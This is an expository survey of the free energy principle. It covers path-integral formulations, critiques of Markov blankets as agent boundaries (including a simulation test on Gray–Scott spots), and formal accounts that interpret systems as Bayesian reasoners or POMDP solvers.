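Since then, much of the work has moved from probabilities of states to probabilities of paths, meaning whole trajectories over a stretch of time. With unit noise, the probability of a path x(t) from a given starting point is proportional to

exp(−¼ ∫ |ẋ − f(x)|² dt)

Here ẋ is the actual rate of change and f(x) is the rate set by the flow. The integral, called the action, measures how far the noise has pushed the system away from the flow, and the most likely path is the one with the least action.

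This change resolves the problem raised in Observation 1. The action is a sum of four terms, one for each group of variables. By Condition 1, the terms for ψ and s do not contain λ, and the terms for a and λ do not contain ψ. If the complete paths of s and a are fixed, the probability therefore splits into a factor for the path of ψ and a factor for the path of λ. So Condition 1 does imply a Markov blanket between paths, even without a steady state, provided the starting points are fixed and the noise in different variables is independent. The original difficulty was that ψ and λ respond to earlier values of the blanket, but conditioning on the complete paths of s and a includes those values.

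The difficulty about beliefs remains, if the expected internal path is now supposed to encode the expected external one. In the chain, away from the two ends of the time interval, minimising the action for given paths of s and a yields

(5/4)λ − λ̈ = a − s/4 and (5/4)ψ − ψ̈ = s − a/4

where two dots mark a second derivative in time. Consider all the blanket paths along which a equals s/4. The right-hand side for λ is then zero, so the most likely internal path stays flat at zero, while the most likely external path still follows s. One internal path corresponds to many external ones, and again no map exists.

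Friston and six co-authors set out the new approach in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (August 2023). A commentary on that paper, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (2024), aims to extend the approach to systems with beliefs about their own beliefs. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues had already surveyed the wider programme in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022). One of its eight authors, Beren Millidge, had also worked with Aguilera on the critical analysis of linear systems, so the programme's supporters and critics overlap a little. The free energy chapter of the thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) has a section on Lagrangians, the functions whose integral over time gives the action.

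Describing the free energy principle in terms of least action suggests a comparison with Hamilton's principle, from which physicists derive the equations of motion in mechanics. In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) observe that different parts of the literature call the two principles similar, analogous or equivalent. They examine a strong reading, on which the principles are equivalent and cover the same phenomena, and a weak reading, on which they are only analogous. They deny that the free energy principle is a new Hamilton's principle.

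Work on paths continued in May 2026. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) links the free energy principle to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, using maximum calibre, a method that considers the distributions over paths consistent with what is known and picks the one with the greatest entropy. It cites the critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai.

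## Can a Markov blanket mark off an agent, and can active inference define one?

Biehl and colleagues criticise the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge in any suitable random process. They do not criticise the work of engineers who build robots to minimise free energy, and who already know where the robot ends and what it is for. A definition of agency needs the stronger claim about emergence, because it has to pick out the agents in a system where nobody has labelled them in advance. It needs a way to find the agent's boundary and a reason for saying that whatever is inside has beliefs and goals.

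### Why the past matters

Friston puts an agent's boundary at a Markov blanket. In most versions of the theory, this means that inside and outside are independent given the present sensory and active states. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely reason to expect this independence and often reason to expect the opposite. Under mild assumptions, however, inside and outside are independent given the whole history of those states.

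A thermostat example with two time steps shows why. At step 1, the heater is on or off with equal probability. By step 2, with probability 0.9, the room is warm if the heater was on and cold if it was off. The control circuit has also recorded the heater's earlier setting, correctly with probability 0.9. A coin toss then determines the heater's new setting.

If you know only the new setting, you know nothing about the old one. The room is warm half the time and the record reads "on" half the time, so if they were independent, both would happen with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.41, because the room and the circuit both depend on whether the heater was on at step 1. If you also know that it was on, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the record gives you no further information about the room.

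This is the discrete counterpart of the previous section's result about paths, and it depends on similar assumptions, such as separate noise inside and outside.

A history is an awkward boundary, though, because it gets longer at every step. *Causal Blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) compresses it by treating two pasts as the same state if they give the same probabilities for what comes next. In the thermostat example, this reduces the past to a single bit, the heater's old setting. But by step 2 that bit is no longer on the boundary, and only the room and the circuit still carry a trace of it.

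### A test on chemical spots

In 1993 the physicist John Pearson showed that the Gray–Scott model, a simple model of two chemicals that react and diffuse, produces spots that grow and divide. When space is short, they compete for one of the chemicals and die. The spots interact only by diffusion, and Friston argued in 2013 that short-range coupling is enough to make remote systems conditionally independent. These spots should therefore have Markov blankets if any simple system does.

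In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) took 500 snapshots of one long simulation and used an image-segmentation algorithm to find 96,315 instances of spots. The "inside" was the average concentration of one chemical in the core of a spot, and the "outside" was the same chemical's average concentration in a ring just beyond the edge. Pearson used the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the edge, as the blanket.

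The measure of dependence was mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. The mutual information between inside and outside was 0.075 nats. Conditioning on a good blanket should bring this close to zero, but conditioning on the flux raised it to 0.130, and conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary lowered it only to 0.061.

The rise occurs because flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. If you know the flux and then learn that the concentration inside is high, you can infer that the concentration outside is probably high too. Statisticians call a joint effect like flux a collider. The earlier thermostat reading, which could be caused by a cold room or a faulty sensor, is another example.

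Flux may have been a poor choice of blanket, but Pearson kept it as the main test because switching to whichever variable gave the best result would have been fitting the blanket to the data. Two averages are also very coarse summaries of the chemical fields. However, discarding detail about the inside or the outside can only reduce the measured dependence, so the full states must be at least as dependent given the same flux. A fuller description of the boundary might be a better blanket.

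Pearson therefore tried thicker boundaries. The table gives the dependence, in nats, between the inside and whatever lies beyond a band of the surrounding field, given the flux and a summary of the band. The "empty disks" are regions of the same size that contain no spot. (Negative values are estimation noise.)

| Region | No band, flux only | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
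| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, and a band roughly one radius thick works as its blanket. But for a round spot, this band covers about 3.6 times the area of the spot itself, which is unusually large for a membrane. The empty disks also have thinner blankets than the spots do. In a field like this, nearly every region has a blanket if you make it thick enough, so having one does not distinguish an organism from the space between organisms.

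The test covers one setting of one model, whose equations contain no noise, although Friston's theory assumes noise. It also looks at single instants, so Virgo, Rosas and Biehl would expect its result. The test does not evaluate their proposal to use the history.

Bruineberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about boundaries on philosophical grounds. They argue that getting from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

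### Boundaries that move

Pearson's algorithm had to find each spot before anyone could measure the flux across its edge. AI alignment researchers met a similar difficulty in 2023. Some of them hoped to use Markov blankets to define the personal boundaries that an AI system should respect. Abram Demski objected that a blanket cannot follow an agent that moves, an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat.

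Suppose a causal diagram has a node for every small region of space at every moment, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes. If it encloses both landing places, it also encloses some empty air, and if it encloses neither, the grasshopper is outside it after the hop. You could instead draw a diagram with one node for the grasshopper wherever it goes. But you would have to identify the agent before drawing that diagram, so you wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

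John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. For conditional independence, the blanket can be any random variable, not only a set of nodes. It can be calculated from many nodes, like the temperature at the surface of the grasshopper's body, wherever the body is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument, which had needlessly assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model.

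Wentworth's answer seems right, but Demski pointed out that variables constructed this way may no longer have clear causal properties. An account of an agent's inputs and outputs needs those properties, as does Friston's division into sensory and active states. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea doesn't specify where the agent is.

### Does a thermometer infer?

Finding a boundary would not settle the question of beliefs. Friston and colleagues use the example of a mercury thermometer, in which the external state ψ is the room temperature, the sensory state s is the temperature of the mercury in the bulb, the active state a is the volume of the mercury, and the internal state λ is the height of the column. Once you know the volume, also knowing the room temperature doesn't help you infer the height. They conclude that you can regard the thermometer either as a physical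 system responding to forces or as something that infers the room temperature.

The thermometer example does not fit the reply's own equations very well. The mercury's temperature determines its volume, and the volume hardly affects the temperature, but the reply's formula (with equal noise in every variable) makes the two affect each other equally strongly. The example also requires the expected height to correspond to a definite belief about the room. This holds only because a given volume of the mercury almost always goes with the same temperature. If the volume fluctuated independently, one expected height could go with several bulb temperatures and therefore several beliefs about the room.

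If the example does work, critics can say that the theory includes too much. A thermometer has no goal, and its "active" state does nothing to the room. If a thermometer can still perform active inference, the term cannot distinguish agents from other things. Pearson discusses a related worry, raised by Raja and colleagues, that an observer can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact, which makes claims about inference hard to falsify.

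The chemical spots show how easily this can happen. Pearson fitted a "belief" about the outside to the state of the inside and calculated a variational free energy from it. This free energy rises as a spot approaches division and falls afterwards. A crude measure of how far a spot's profile is from the average follows almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. Neither curve is evidence of inference, because the equations that drive the spots do not involve beliefs.

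Defenders mostly accept that the theory covers such cases. *The Physics of 'As If'*, by Friston, says the phrase "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that permits more than one interpretation. Friston compares this to the moon, which moves as if it were a sphere. That description is exact for an astronomer studying the moon's orbit, and the craters matter only for a landing.

Treating the moon as a sphere saves work because the astronomer can ignore the craters. Describing the thermometer as having a "belief" doesn't save work in this way, because you first need the joint steady-state density of the thermometer and the room, and by then you already have the answer. Friston and colleagues see the practical value in design, where someone who wanted to build a thermometer could start from a model of how temperatures cause readings and derive the dynamics from it. That is a reasonable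 way to design things, but it belongs to the work that assumes an agent from the start.

Some defenders also hold that a blanket is not enough. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference and argue that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous.

### Interpretation maps

Friston's theory compares a system's beliefs with its actual environment. In a later paper, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor ask only whether the beliefs change as they should when new information arrives. They introduce the interpretation map, a function that assigns a belief to each of the system's internal states.

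Write q(h|λ) for the belief about a hidden state h when the internal state is λ. The hidden state is part of the interpretation and need not exist in the real world. The interpretation also contains a model κ(h′,s|h,a), the probability that h changes to h′ and the system receives the input s when it takes the action a. If the input takes the system from λ to λ′, consistency requires

q(h′|λ′) = (1/N) Σ_h κ(h′,s|h,a) q(h|λ)

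where N is the probability of the input s under the model and the old belief. This is Bayes' theorem, with the physical change from λ to λ′ doing the updating. It must hold for every internal state, every input that the model allows, and every λ′ that can follow.

For example, a circuit might raise λ by one at each "cold" reading and lower it by one at each "warm" reading. Here h is the season, which stays fixed, and under the model the sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.8 in winter and 0.2 in summer. Each "cold" reading should then multiply the odds of winter by four. A map that assigns odds of 4^λ to 1 to winter is therefore consistent, and the probability of winter is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.8 at λ = 1 and about 0.94 at λ = 2.

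The equation does rule out some interpretations. For example, this one fails if the counter stops at 3, because another "cold" reading should raise the odds from 64 to 256 but leaves λ unchanged. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that requiring exact updating excludes approximate inference, which the free energy principle allows.

In other respects the equation is permissive. The circuit could be in a refrigerator in July, and its "belief" in winter would be wrong but consistent. One can also choose a model in which the inputs carry no information about h. A belief that never changes is then consistent for any system, much like the fixed belief in the chain behind Observation 5. Still, interpretation maps avoid one of the problems with the revised free energy principle, because the belief depends on the system's actual internal state, whereas Friston and colleagues had to use an average.

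### From beliefs to goals

A circuit that only counts readings has no goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, therefore add a second requirement. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which an agent cannot see the hidden state directly but receives rewards that depend on it and on the agent's actions. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If π* is the policy that does this, the action at each internal state must be the optimal one for the belief at that state:

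a(λ) = π*(q(·|λ))

Suppose the counting circuit also controls a heater. The reward for heating is 1 in winter and −2 in summer, and the reward for not heating is always 0. Under the model, the heater affects neither the season nor the readings. Heating is then worthwhile when the probability of winter is above 2/3. A circuit that heats whenever λ is at least 1 therefore acts optimally in every state, and one can interpret it as solving this problem, although the rewards exist only in the interpretation and the circuit never receives them.

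Biehl and Virgo prove that such machines exist by constructing one from Edward Sondik's 1978 solution to a decision problem. They define an agent as such a machine together with its problem, so you cannot say whether a machine is an agent without naming a problem that it solves.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that, in deterministic systems, an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer first specifies a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if there are starting states from which it and its environment stay in the good set forever. Its beliefs specify which states are possible but assign no probabilities. Because these beliefs may be trivial, the theorem also covers simple robots that do their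 job with no apparent model of the world.

### Judging by behaviour alone

An interpretation map requires access to a system's internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) avoid this requirement in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as a rational agent is a stance an observer can choose to take. They describe a system only by the probabilities of its outputs given its past inputs and outputs. An interpretation is an imaginary environment with a success signal, and it fits if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

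Every system has such an interpretation. Any deterministic behaviour is also the uniquely best response to some environment, such as one in which any departure from that behaviour rules out success. Random behaviour cannot be uniquely best, because whenever it is best, the deterministic behaviours it mixes do equally well. McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone may not be enough to separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

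Their framework also changes how beliefs update. Suppose that success on the first step leads to environment X, where only action A can succeed, and failure leads to Y, where only B can. The system cannot tell which environment it is in, but X has a probability of 0.9. Its best action is still B, because in X it has already succeeded and another success doesn't matter. It therefore behaves as if it were certain of being in Y. In what McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering", the attributed belief takes account of the inputs and also assumes that success has not happened yet.

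### Which interpretation, and whose boundary?

These accounts usually allow many interpretations of the same system. The heater circuit is optimal for any summer cost between 1 and 4. If the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time under the model, the range widens to between 1 and 9. The hidden state could be anything with the same probabilities as the season. If every action earns the same reward, every action is optimal, so any machine with a consistent belief solves that problem too.

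McGregor and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because it reflects the observer's freedom to choose a stance, but they admit that their framework cannot rank the interpretations. One can always say that an animal believes it must do exactly what it does, but this is almost never useful. Dennett thought that treating something as an agent was worthwhile when doing so predicted its behaviour better than physics did, and neither consistency nor optimality measures that predictive advantage. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and computation could help, since an interpretation might then have to suit what a system can work out. Another possibility is to consider how the system came about. Biehl and Virgo note that their own definition ignores a machine's origins, whereas Kenton and colleagues took them into account in *Discovering Agents* (2022).

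These approaches also leave open where to draw the boundary. Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose inputs, outputs and internal states are already separated, and McGregor and colleagues start with a list of inputs and outputs. If you count the heater as part of the machine, the output becomes heat, and the set of possible interpretations changes. Biehl and Virgo treat finding boundaries as a separate problem and cite Friston's 2013 paper among the early steps towards solving it.
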